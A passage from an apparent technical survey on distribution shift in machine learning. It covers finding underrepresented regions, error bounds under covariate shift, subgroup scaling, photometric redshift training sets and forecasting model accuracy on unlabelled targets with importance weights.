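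TRACE also changes the bottom of the fraction. The 2024 version of ROOT uses the share of trial participants kept, while TRACE uses the share of the target kept. This changes the answer in the three-region example, as the variances below show for α² = 1 everywhere and a constant treatment effect:

| Regions kept | Dividing by trial share squared | Dividing by target share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.39 | 2.39 |
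| A and B | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| A | 0.47 | 1.43 |

The first version drops B as well as C, although B's weight is only 1.2. The second drops only C. Dividing by the target share is also necessary to make the weighted result an average over the remaining part of the target. If α² in region C were a tenth as large, the second version would keep all three regions, even though C's weight would still be 6.

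Both methods assume overlap, so they can find groups with too few participants but not groups with none. ROOT's random search may also miss the best tree. Parikh and colleagues leave open whether the final standard error should account for choosing the groups from the same data.

### Tracing a mismatch back from test errors

Influence-based debugging starts from a model's errors instead of the two populations. The influence of a training point is the change in the model's loss on chosen test points when that point gets slightly more weight in training. A negative influence means more data like that point would probably help.

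Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, tested this on hospital records, using a model that predicted which patients would be readmitted. They removed all but 17 of the 169 readmitted patients in their forties from a training set of about 20,000 patients. They then measured how different kinds of training patients influenced the loss for test patients in their forties. To avoid retraining the model for every patient, they held the structure of its decision trees fixed and calculated how the predictions in the leaves would change.

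The remaining readmitted patients in their forties had an average influence of −0.51. The other three combinations of age group and outcome had averages between −0.011 and 0.010, so the method clearly indicated which kind of patient was missing.

Weights based on age alone would have missed the shortage of readmitted patients in their forties. If the target has the original mix of patients, this group has a weight of about 10, while all people in their forties have a weight of only about 1.1, as do readmitted patients of all ages combined. The readmission rate among people in their forties fell from 9% to about 1% in the training data, and input weights can't reveal this outcome shift.

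Computing influence requires labelled test data and a trained model, and a helpful training point is not always a rare one. Sharchilev and colleagues knew which patients they had removed, and compared four groups defined in advance. An analyst without that knowledge would have a harder task than the one in the experiment. They would have to start from the test points with the highest losses, rank the training points by influence, and look for what the most helpful ones have in common.

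### Minimum size and held-out confirmation

Every search for regions needs a minimum region size, or it will find tiny groups whose weights are mostly noise. The minimum should apply to the number of target points, because requiring 50 source points in every leaf would stop a tree from isolating the regions that the source lacks. With the example's sample sizes, a leaf with 5 source points and 50 target points has an estimated weight of 90. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 36 to 226, but even at the lower end the leaf is badly underrepresented.

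Searching many regions makes the largest estimated weight too high even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose the two populations are identical and an analyst compares 200 regions that should each contain about 180 source points and 20 target points. The largest estimated weight will typically be about 1.7 by chance. A tree makes this problem worse because it tries many thresholds for each variable and picks the one that separates the weights best.

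The remedy is to find the regions with one half of each sample and calculate their weights with the other. The second half wasn't used to choose the regions, so a weight that was high only by chance will usually fall back towards 1. In the three-region example, the held-out half would contain about 225 source points and 150 target points from region C, for a weight of 6 with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 7.2. If the analyst confirms 20 regions this way, the intervals must still allow for 20 comparisons. Confirming that accuracy has dropped in a region requires a different test, such as SHIFT, which a later section describes.

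### How finely to divide the data

Even with perfect weights, the amount of underrepresentation depends on how finely the analyst divides the data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this for a related measure, the share of a population in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. A state is any combination of conditions that might affect a model, such as an activity and a sensor angle.

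One of their datasets contains 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Dividing the recordings by activity gives 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The share of the data in poorly supported states rises with each division, even though the data stay the same. The same happens in the three-region example. Region C has 450 source points, but dividing it evenly into 100 smaller regions would leave about half of those regions with fewer than five points.

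With still finer states, about 95% of another set of motion recordings fell in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code and concluded that such gaps are a general property of machine-learning data. The matching figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because both depend on the sample size and the choice of states. Only about 14 of the hospital admissions had a diagnosis shared by at least five patients. A larger sample from the same hospital would lower the 95% figure even if the mix of patients stayed the same.

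This measure, unlike an importance weight, counts examples in a single sample, so a state can be poorly supported even if it is equally common in the source and the target. For states that never appear in the sample, Pal and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of states seen exactly once by the sample size. If 55 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared only once, about 20% of future admissions would have a diagnosis not yet seen.

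Gaps are easy to miss in coarse regions, as with the new scanner in region C, while in very fine regions ordinary sampling noise can look like a gap. A practical approach is to start with coarse regions and split one only if its parts have clearly different weights on held-out data. The first splits should use variables that experts expect to affect the labels. The analyst should also report results for at least two levels of detail, since a claim such as "40% of the target is underrepresented" can't be interpreted without the list of regions.

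## When underrepresentation leads to higher error

A model can have low error in a region with a high weight, even when the weight is confirmed on held-out data. Its error there depends mostly on how many source points the region contains, how hard their labels are to predict, and how much of what the model learns from other regions also applies there.

### Relative scarcity and local counts

The effect of scarcity is easiest to see in local averaging, which predicts the label at x by averaging the labels of all source points within a distance h. Its error has two parts, bias and variance. The bias arises because the neighbours differ from x, and it can grow with h. The variance comes from noise in the neighbours' labels and equals the noise variance divided by the number of neighbours, so it falls with more neighbours.

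Suppose that region C is one unit wide, with its 450 source points evenly spaced. The true value changes no faster than the input does, and the label noise has a variance of 1. A neighbourhood of radius h then contains about 900h points, and the squared error is at most h² + 1/(900h):

| Source points in C | Radius | Points in neighbourhood | Squared bias, at most | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
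| 450 | 0.02 | 18 | 0.0004 | 0.0556 | 0.056 |
| 450 | 0.08 | 72 | 0.0064 | 0.0139 | 0.020 |
| 450 | 0.3 | 270 | 0.09 | 0.0037 | 0.094 |
| 450,000 | 0.008 | 7,200 | 0.00006 | 0.00014 | 0.0002 |

With 450 points, a radius of about 0.08 gives the best compromise. If the source were a thousand times larger, C's weight would still be 6, but the best limit on the error would be 100 times lower. Region A has 14 times as many points as C in either case. If A is as wide and as hard as C, its limit is about six times lower. The two limits then differ by 0.017 in the small source and by 0.00017 in the large one, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

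A region with a low weight can also have too little data. For example, a region that contains 0.1% of each sample has a weight of 1 but only 9 of the 9,000 source points. In the neighbour-counting estimator, unusually large balls indicate such regions.

### From one point to the whole target

Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, extend this argument to the average error over the target. Their measure of how badly the source serves the target is

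ρ_h(P, Q) = the average over the target of 1 / P(ball of radius h around x)

where P(ball) is the share of the source that falls inside the ball. If the points in each of the three regions are all within h of each other, and the regions are further apart than that, then

ρ = 0.40/0.70 + 0.30/0.25 + 0.30/0.05 = 7.8

The three terms are the importance weights. Without any shift, each term would be 1 and the total would be 3.

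For local averaging under covariate shift, Pathak and colleagues prove that

average squared error ≤ c × [L²h^(2β) + (M² + σ²) × ρ_h / n]

where n is the number of source points, σ² is the noise variance, M is the largest absolute true value and c is a constant. L and β describe smoothness: the true value changes by at most L × distance^β between two points. The first term is the bias and the second is mainly the variance. M appears because the method outputs 0 where it finds no neighbours. The weights enter only through ρ_h/n, which is the target's average of one over the expected local count. A thousand times more source data therefore makes the second term a thousand times smaller at the same radius.

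If no weight exceeds b, the guarantee is the same as for n/b labelled points from the target. In the example, that is 9,000/6 = 1,500 points. A target sample of that size would contain about 600 points in A, 450 in B and 450 in C. The source has at least that many in every region and far more in A and B, so the figure is cautious.

When some weights are unbounded, ρ_h can grow faster as the radius h shrinks, and extra data then reduces error less. With one input and β = 1, a thousandfold increase in data lowers the error 100-fold if ρ_h grows like 1/h, the usual rate without a shift, but only 16-fold if it grows like 1/h³. Pathak and colleagues also prove that no other method can guarantee that error falls faster for all pairs of populations with the same growth in ρ_h.

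The measure is infinite if part of the target lies more than h from all of the source's range, so it also detects missing regions. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (Trottner, 2023) proves a similar bound for data collected in sequence, such as speech, where successive points are not independent. Some shifts make prediction easier. If every target point were in region A, ρ would be 1/0.70 ≈ 1.4, lower than the value of 3 when there is no shift.

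Measures of this kind become infinite when the inputs have no upper or lower limit. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces them with a "transfer function", the average of p(x)^(−γ) over the target distribution, where p(x) is the source density. A larger γ gives more weight to regions where the source is sparse. Let γ* be the value of γ above which this average is infinite. Ignoring logarithms, the error with source data alone falls at the rate n^(−γ*) or n^(−r), whichever is slower, where r = 2β/(2β + d) and d is the number of inputs. A shift therefore leaves the rate unchanged as long as γ* is above r. With one input and β = 1, r is 2/3. If γ* is 1/3, a thousandfold increase in data lowers the error 10-fold instead of 100-fold.

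Under the new theory, source and target labels together can also give a lower error than either sample alone. This happens when one sample covers the sparse parts of the target well enough to reach the normal rate, the other does not, and their sizes fall in a certain range. For example, with 10,000 source labels at γ* = 0.8 and 150,000 target labels at γ* = 0.5, the error is about 0.0022 from the source alone, 0.0026 from the target alone, and 0.0012 from both, leaving out constants and logarithms. The combined result comes from a method that averages over nearest neighbours and varies their number from place to place. The theory does not cover bell curves, because their density falls too quickly in the tails.

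These results describe worst cases for methods that assume only smoothness, which need enormous samples when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, r is 1/6, so even without a shift, a thousandfold increase in data lowers the error only about threefold. Models that predict well from images or long patient records must be using more structure than smoothness, so the number of training examples near a point in the raw input space predicts their errors poorly.

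### Scaling laws for subgroups

How much a model gains from more examples of a group is something researchers can measure directly. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, trained models on many subsets of five datasets, varying both the size of the training set and the mix of two groups. They then fitted a curve to each group's loss:

loss ≈ u × n_g^(−a) + v × n^(−b) + δ

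Here n_g is the number of training points from the group and n is the total number from all groups. Only the group's own data can reduce the first term, data from any group can reduce the second, and δ remains however much data there is.

The fitted curves differ greatly across datasets. When the task was to tell whether the subject of a photo moves by air or by land, increasing the number of animal photos from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the fitted error on animals from about 14% to 5%, while adding vehicle photos has almost no effect on it. When the task was to predict high income from census data, the same increase in the number of women, with the total held fixed, lowers the fitted error for women by about 0.02 percentage points. The two groups can also affect each other unequally. In a skin-lesion dataset, images of patients aged 55 or over lowered the error on younger patients, but the fitted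 curve shows no benefit to older patients from images of younger ones.

A model can be accurate on a rare group if it can learn most of what it needs from other groups. Suppose two groups follow the same linear rule except for a constant offset, as when one hospital's instrument reads slightly high. The model can learn the shared rule from both groups and needs the rare group's data only to estimate the offset. Estimating the offset adds about 1/n_g of the noise variance to the squared error, where n_g is the number of training points from the rare group. With 450 points, this is 0.2% of the noise variance.

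These curves are better for describing past results than for planning. Rolf and colleagues fitted them to a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used them to choose the mix for a new training set. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower loss for the worse-off genre than equal shares or population shares did. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of reviews of history books in a new set of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%. The curves also assume that more data never hurts, but removing skin-image studies with few malignant lesions sometimes improved results on studies with many.

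### Easy rare regions and hard common ones

In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict which groups need their own data. They trained models on coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then fine-tuned each model on 11 datasets of equal size, across which the share of one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

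The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity nor its initial error reliably predicted how much performance on that group would improve as its share of the training data rose. Performance did not improve for some groups that made up less than 20% of the original training data, or for some of the groups with the highest losses.

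The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues measured it between examples with the same label, using the total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A model trained to tell odd digits from even ones represented red and green digits almost alike, and did equally well on a colour missing from the fine-tuning data. It represented digits above and below five differently, and its accuracy on either group dropped sharply when that group was missing. The same relationship held across the groups in the three real datasets.

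This fits the local-count argument if neighbourhoods are drawn in the model's representation instead of the raw inputs, because groups that overlap there supply neighbours for each other. Alloula and colleagues also prove that changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most four times the distance between the groups, plus any change in overall accuracy. This bound is weak in practice. The distance between high and low digits was 0.17, which gives a limit of 68 percentage points, so the measured correlation is stronger evidence.

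In most of these experiments, the original training had already included some data from each group, so "0%" referred only to the fine-tuning data. Models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, but the effect of a group's share was almost ten times as strong. Data from a group may have been necessary in the original training even if it seems unnecessary during fine-tuning.

Conversely, a region can be common in the source but still have high error because it is hard to predict. If a fifth of the labels in a region are wrong at random, even a perfect model will appear to be wrong at least 20% of the time there, and δ in the scaling law will be high. More data of the same kind cannot reduce this minimum error, though better labels or an additional measurement might. Difficult classes also complicate the comparison of ImageNet with LAIONet, which a later section covers.

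### Models that extrapolate

A model whose form matches the true relation can predict well in regions where the training data has few points or none. For example, a straight line might be fitted to 9,000 patients with an average age of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 years. At age 60, six standard deviations above the average, the variance of its prediction is (1 + 6²)/9,000 times the noise variance. This is as precise as averaging the outcomes of about 243 patients aged 60, although the 9,000 almost certainly include none.

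Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, analyse models that include linear and polynomial regression. If the true relation belongs to a family with D adjustable components and no weight exceeds B, the squared error of a suitably penalised fit is at most proportional to B × D/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Scarcity still raises this bound by a factor of B, but the bound falls almost as fast as 1/n, much faster than for local averaging. The source points do not have to be weighted, and B is used only to set the penalty.

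Doctors learn whether a patient would be readmitted after a hospital stay of a given length only if they discharge the patient at that point. If a hospital discharges everyone whose predicted risk falls below a fixed threshold, it may never observe some lengths of stay. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, study a policy that instead discharges patients in order of priority until the ward reaches a target number. Because arrivals vary from day to day, every type of patient has some chance of leaving after every possible length of stay. They prove that repeated retraining then recovers the true risk curve, provided the model has the right form. The observations need not be evenly spread, but every length of stay must have a nonzero probability. In simulations, the policy lowered the error of the risk estimates by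 24% to 25% compared with existing kinds of policy.

Source data cannot confirm that an extrapolation is correct. If risk rises steadily up to age 45 and steeply afterwards, a line fitted to younger patients will fit them well but underestimate risk at 60. The calculated precision at age 60 will still look excellent, because the calculation assumes that the line is right.

### Galaxy surveys with missing regions

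The Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey will photograph about a billion galaxies, and most of their redshifts will have to come from models trained on the brighter galaxies that have spectra. In *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance*, Crafford, Malz and colleagues (2026) used simulated galaxies with known redshifts to test what happens when training data lack whole regions. They made six training sets by filtering the galaxies to imitate the selection rules of six existing samples. A seventh training set, the control, had the same mix of galaxies as the test set, which contained about 31,000.

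To measure coverage, they divided redshift and brightness into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one test galaxy. Coverage was the share of those cells that also contained a training galaxy, averaged over six colour filters. It was about 10% for the training set modelled on the BOSS survey and 25% for the one modelled on GAMA, both of which favour bright galaxies.

The table shows results for two of the five methods. CMNN is close to local averaging, since it bases each prediction on training galaxies with similar colours. PZFlow models the joint distribution of redshift and brightness and usually gives no estimate for a galaxy unlike its training data. Outliers are predictions with exceptionally large errors.

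| Training set | Galaxies | What it covers | CMNN outliers | PZFlow, no estimate | PZFlow, outlier or no estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 195 | About 10% | 10.2% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| GAMA | 2,099 | About 25% | 3.8% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| HSC | 14,253 | Nearly everything | 16.0% | 0% | 19.8% |
| zCOSMOS | 32,089 | Nothing beyond redshift 1.5 | 26.0% | 81.7% | 84.6% |
| DEEP2 | 38,385 | A gap between redshifts 0.3 and 0.6 | 15.4% | 51.4% | 71.6% |
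| VVDS | 80,845 | Most, but fewer faint galaxies | 21.2% | 43.9% | 65.1% |
| Control | 30,953 | Same mix as the test set | 12.9% | 0% | 13.7% |

Training on zCOSMOS instead of the control, which is almost the same size, doubled CMNN's outliers and left PZFlow without an estimate for four fifths of the test galaxies. Training on HSC also gave better results than training on VVDS, even though HSC has less than a fifth as many galaxies. Crafford and colleagues found the same pattern with a score that rewards a method for giving high probability to the true redshift. For most methods, the score improved fairly steadily with coverage but varied much more among training sets of similar size.

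CMNN's low outlier rates for BOSS and GAMA are misleading because the cut-off for an outlier depends on the spread of the errors. When nearly all predictions are poor, few count as outliers. When PZFlow fails, it gives no estimate, while CMNN gives a plausible-looking one with no warning. FlexZBoost, a third method, did worse on most measures with GAMA than with BOSS, although GAMA had more galaxies and better coverage. With BOSS, it mostly gave broad distributions that showed the uncertainty, but with GAMA it more often gave narrow distributions around wrong values.

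In a milder test, Crafford and colleagues gradually thinned out distant galaxies, and most measures hardly changed except in the most severe case. With the survey results, this suggests that empty regions do much more harm than sparse ones, as the local-count argument predicts for a large source. However, their coverage measure counts a cell with one training galaxy the same as a cell with a thousand, and it uses the true redshifts, which an analyst would not have for a real target. Some of the filters also select on redshift itself, which changes the relation between brightness and redshift, so part of the added error may come from outcome shift.

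Sometimes a model can avoid the missing region by ignoring the variable that defines it. In *Degradation analysis in the estimation of photometric redshifts from non-representative training sets* (Rivera, Moraes and colleagues, 2018), the training galaxies were also too bright. Rivera and colleagues trained on four colours (differences in brightness between filters) instead of five brightnesses. A faint galaxy can have the same colours as a bright one, so the source covered the target much better. When the source was representative, using colours did not reduce accuracy. The approach assumes that redshift depends mostly on colour, and they note that this assumption becomes less accurate the fainter the target galaxies are.

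### Ranking regions by their effect on error

Since neither a weight nor a local count measures error, the final ranking of regions should use labelled results. A model's error on the target is the sum over regions of target share × error, which suggests this score for each region:

target share × excess error

The excess error is the model's error on target cases in the region minus its overall error on source test data. In the three-region example, the overall source error is 7.5%:

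| Region | Weight | Target share | Error | Excess error (points) | Score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 40% | 5% | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 30% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 6 | 30% | 30% | 22.5 | 6.75 |

The scores add up to 6.5 percentage points, the accuracy gap between 92.5% and 86%. A tiny region scores close to zero even if its weight is high.

The errors should be measured with target labels, because the model may do worse on target cases than on source cases from the same region. In the earlier example with two scanners, the error in region C is 30% on the source but 62.5% on the target, and using the target error raises the score from 6.75 to 16.5. Unlabelled data, however, are enough to estimate the target shares.

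A random sample of 200 labelled target points would include about 60 from each of regions B and C. If the errors are as in the table, C's score of 6.75 has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it is clearly above zero. B's score of 0.75 has a standard error of about 1.2, so its true score could easily be zero or negative. The sample would include only about four points from a region with 2% of the target. For regions this small, it is better to set a number of labels for each region, pick points at random within it, and multiply each result by the region's share of the unlabelled data. The analyst should choose the regions before looking at these labels, because otherwise the highest score will partly reflect luck.

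A high score shows where the extra errors are, but it does not show that more data would remove them. One test is to retrain the model with half of the region's source points. If the error in region C is 36% with 225 points and 30% with 450, more examples will probably help. If it is 30% both times, the cause is more likely noisy labels, a missing variable or a model of the wrong form.

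## Predicting accuracy on a target without labels

Measuring errors region by region requires target labels, which often do not exist yet. A lender, for example, learns whether a borrower has defaulted only months after making the loan. Until labels arrive, reweighted accuracy can serve as a forecast. In the three-region example, the forecast for the target is 86%, 6.5 points below source accuracy.

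### Putting an interval around the forecast

The forecast uses labelled source points that the model did not train on. If c_i is 1 when the model is right about point i and 0 when it is wrong, then

forecast = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

standard error = √(Σ w_i² (c_i − forecast)²) / Σ w_i

With 9,000 such points in the example, the standard error is 0.72 percentage points, as before, so the 95% interval runs from 84.6% to 87.4%.

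This formula treats the weights as known. Estimating them by counting the points in each region affects the standard error in two ways. Counting regions among the same 9,000 points lowers it to 0.68 percentage points, because hard cases get smaller weights when the sample happens to contain too many of them. Estimating the target shares from only 1,000 points raises it to 0.76, and with 100 target points it would be 1.3. A bootstrap that refits the weights on every resample captures both effects.

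Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, also note that estimating the weights can reduce the variance. They then reduce it further with a second model that guesses the missing labels. Their method scores the classifier against these guesses on both the target and the weighted source, and adds a multiple of the difference to the forecast. If the weighted source is harder than the target by chance, the classifier tends to score lower against the guesses there too, and the correction raises the forecast. When the multiple is chosen from the data, the variance in large samples is never higher than with weighting alone, however bad the guesses are. The method also works for the true and false positive rates. It requires overlap, no outcome shift, and weights that are known or come from a correctly specified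 model.

An analyst can use a range of class weights to compute a range of predicted accuracies. In the earlier disease example, the method of Li and colleagues put the weight for ill patients between about 2.2 and 3.9. Ill patients would then make up 22% to 39% of the target, and accuracy would be between 89.2% and 91.7% if the two recalls are exact.

All these intervals account only for sampling noise. In the earlier case of outcome shift in region C, the interval around 86% excludes the true accuracy of 80%, and more data only narrows the interval.

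### Mandoline

Weights on raw features can fail when the source and target differ in ways unrelated to the model's errors. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two variables. One lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target, but has no effect on the errors. Every source point then has a weight of zero, so the weights can't be used to estimate accuracy on the target. Weighting on the other variable alone gives the correct estimate.

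Mandoline, their method, relies on a person to say which differences matter:

1. The user writes slicing functions, which are short rules that answer yes or no about an input, such as whether a film review contains the word "not".
2. Each input becomes a list of these answers.
3. A version of KLIEP fits weights to the lists, using half of the source. The logarithm of a weight is a sum of one term per rule, plus a term for each pair of rules that the user marks as related.
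4. The other half of the source supplies the weighted accuracy.

Ten rules can produce 1,024 different lists, but without pairs there are only ten coefficients to fit.

Errors in a rule hide part of the shift. Suppose that 1% of source photos and 30% of target photos are blurry, and that a rule flags 90% of blurry photos and 10% of sharp ones. It then flags 10.8% of the source and 34% of the target, so flagged photos get a weight of 3.1, although the true weight for blurry photos is 30. Mandoline lets the user specify how often a flagged photo is actually blurry in each dataset, and fits the weights to the true property instead of the flag. It still cannot identify which flagged source photos are blurry, so each gets the average weight over the two possibilities, which is again 3.1 in this example. The correction can help only if there are several rules or if a rule's error rates differ between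 the datasets.

Chen, Goel and colleagues compared Mandoline with standard weights on the model's features. The table shows the average error of the forecasts in percentage points, with the largest error for any model in the last column:

| Forecast | Faces | Comments | Sentence pairs | Sentence pairs, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Domain classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 17.9 |
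| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| uLSIF | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

In the first test, a model classified faces as male or female, and blurry photos made up 1% of the source and 30% of the target. In the second, a model detected toxic comments, and the proportion of comments mentioning groups such as women differed between source and target. The domain classifier had a smaller error than Mandoline in the second test, though both errors were tiny. Replacing the labels for these groups with simple keyword rules did not make Mandoline's estimates worse.

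These two tests favour Mandoline, because the researchers created each shift by changing the mix of the properties they gave it as slices. In the third, harder test, eight models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the target covered many more kinds of text than the source. The slices recorded only which answer a model gave and how uncertain it was. The averages for the eight models vary too much to separate the methods clearly, but Mandoline avoided the very large errors.

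The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of slices. In another test, the target consisted of sentence pairs that share most of their words and were designed to trick models. With one slice for shared words, the forecast was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for likely negative answers, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Adding the domain classifier's output as another slice reduced it to 0.6 points, but the domain classifier did just as well alone.

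### Forecasting code scores from prompts

Benchmarks for language models that write programs are expensive because each problem needs tests to check the answer. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, try to forecast a model's score on a new benchmark from its prompts alone. Their method, BIS, reweights the model's scores on an existing benchmark:

1. BERT, an early language model, turns each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers.
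2. Two neural networks called importance-weighted autoencoders learn the distribution of the embeddings, one for the old prompts and one for the new.
3. The weight of an old prompt is its density according to the second network divided by its density according to the first.
4. BIS lowers the top tenth of the weights to the 90th percentile, rescales them, and averages the old scores.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four CodeLlama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used two prompt sets, BigCodeBench (1,140 problems) and a combination of HumanEval and seven EvoEval sets (992 problems), and forecast the scores on each from the other. On CodeBLEU, which measures how similar a program is to a reference solution, the average error was 1.1 points and the largest was 1.9. For the smallest model only, they also measured the share of programs that pass their tests, and the forecasts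 missed by 2.2 and 2.1 points.

These errors are less impressive than they look. Linear regression had an average error of 1.7 points on CodeBLEU, and its errors when forecasting from one benchmark to the other were equal in size and opposite in sign to those in the reverse direction. Forecasting no change would produce exactly this pattern, which suggests that the average scores on the two benchmarks differed by only about 1.7 points. BIS beat that figure with its chosen clipping level, but the other levels tested gave average errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points. Shi and colleagues chose the level using these same results, which someone forecasting a new benchmark would not have. With only 100 prompts in each set, errors reached 17 points.

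### Deployment-weighted scores

A benchmark may also have the wrong mix of problems for a particular use. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, using importance weights based on a stated property of each problem, such as its difficulty level.

Their estimator, LACE, is for cases where people have graded only a random subset of the answers. Cheap signals, such as another language model's opinion of each answer, are available for all of them. With a single signal, the formula is

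score = graded accuracy − β × (signal on graded problems − signal on all problems)

where all three averages use the weights. Suppose that people grade 100 of 500 problems and the weighted accuracy is 60%. The judging model's weighted average is 70% on the graded problems and 66% on all 500, so the graded ones were probably a little too easy. With β = 0.8, the score becomes 60 − 0.8 × 4 = 56.8%. The judge can be biased, because a judge that is ten points too generous everywhere raises both averages equally.

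The coefficient β depends on how well the signals predict the grades. In large samples, the correction multiplies the variance of the score by 1 − (1 − π)R², where π is the fraction of answers graded and R² is the fraction of the weighted variation in correctness that the signals explain. With a fifth of the answers graded and an R² of 0.5, the variance falls by 40%. This result also gives an interval if the deployment weights are known and bounded.

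Zhang, Lyu and colleagues report no experiments on deployment-weighted scores, but they did test the estimator for accuracy at each level of a property, on eight benchmarks and three models with 50 to 200 grades out of 500. Its mean squared error was 5.5 times lower than that of the grades alone, compared with 2.6 times lower for the best alternative. This is good evidence that easily obtained signals reduce the amount of grading needed. However, the target in these tests was the rest of the same benchmark, so they don't show how well the estimator would forecast accuracy on a different population.

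### Choosing which recordings to label

When people choose which examples to label, the labelled part of an evaluation set can be unrepresentative. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested whether weights can correct this. They took 1,620 ten-second recordings from 15 kinds of place, pretended that only 50 to 1,550 had labels, and compared the accuracy predicted from those with the accuracy on the full set. The labelled recordings are the source here, and the full set is the target.

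No weight estimator was best throughout:

- When the labelled recordings were as different from each other as possible, unweighted accuracy was too low. A domain classifier corrected it best, especially with 300 labels or fewer.
- When they were the central examples of clusters, the domain classifier made accuracy too high. Density estimates and a nearest-neighbour method stayed close to the truth.
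- When they were the ones the model was least sure about, none of the estimators corrected the bias.

Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues conclude that weighting consistently gives more realistic estimates, but the third result contradicts this. Weighting probably failed there because of a lack of overlap. The weights were based on the same embeddings the model uses to calculate its confidence, so there were no labelled recordings in the part of the embedding space where the model is confident.

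Labelling at random avoids the bias but gives noisy results when there are few labels. At 60% accuracy, 100 random labels have a standard error of about 5 points. A compromise is to make uncertain recordings more likely to be labelled while giving every recording some chance. Whoever sets these chances knows the correct weights, so they don't have to estimate them.

### What makes forecasts fail

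Outcome shift can make a weighted forecast worse than no forecast at all. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one test, customers really became less active. In another, a fault in joining two database tables set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. The table shows the average error in forecasting the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall:

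| What changed | Forecasting no change | Importance weights | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

In the source, customers with no recorded activity really are inactive and often cancel. After the recording fault, many customers with the same record are active and likely to stay. Giving more weight to the inactive source customers therefore predicts accuracy for the wrong population. Optimal transport matches each target record to a source record and gives it that record's label, which suits a recording fault but not a change in behaviour.

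The inputs alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but the database's logs may show that a join failed. Leest and colleagues use such information to reproduce the fault in the labelled source data, and apply weights only for the change in customers. Treating the two changes separately generally improved the forecasts.

If the source covers only part of the target, the forecast applies only to that part. Shi and colleagues recommend adding more varied source prompts when the weights are extreme, or testing the prompts with unusual weights in the usual way.

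With language models, the embedding may also miss what makes a prompt hard. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. Easy problems make up 80% of the old benchmark and 40% of the new one, so the model scores 78% on the old and 54% on the new. If easy and hard problems use similar words and cover the same topics, their embeddings may be almost the same. All the weights will then be close to 1, and the forecast will be about 78%. The weights will also pass a balance check on the embeddings and have a high effective sample size. Weighting by a stated difficulty level, as LACE does, would fix this example if someone has rated the new problems on the same scale.

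### Letting inputs and labels change together

The sparse joint shift assumption introduced earlier allows some outcome shift, because it lets the labels and a few features change together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used it to build SEES, a method for forecasting accuracy. The version for categorical data tries every set of features up to a fixed small size. For each set, it looks for weights that depend only on those features and the label, and that make the source match the target's features and model predictions. It then forecasts accuracy with the weights that give the best match.

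In a test on COVID-19 data, 40% of younger people and 40% of older people in the source were infected. The researchers raised these rates to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people in the target, so the correct weight for infected people is 1.25 if they are younger and 2 if they are older.

A made-up example shows how to estimate these weights from unlabelled data. Suppose that 60% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have a cough. If 52% of older people in the target have a cough, then (52 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 80% of them are infected. This is black-box shift estimation applied separately to each age group, except that SEES must also identify age as the feature to split on.

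SEES found it and predicted an accuracy gap of 16.7 points, while the true gap was 15.5. Black-box shift estimation, which gives all infected people the same weight, predicted 26.3 points. KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, predicted only 1.6.

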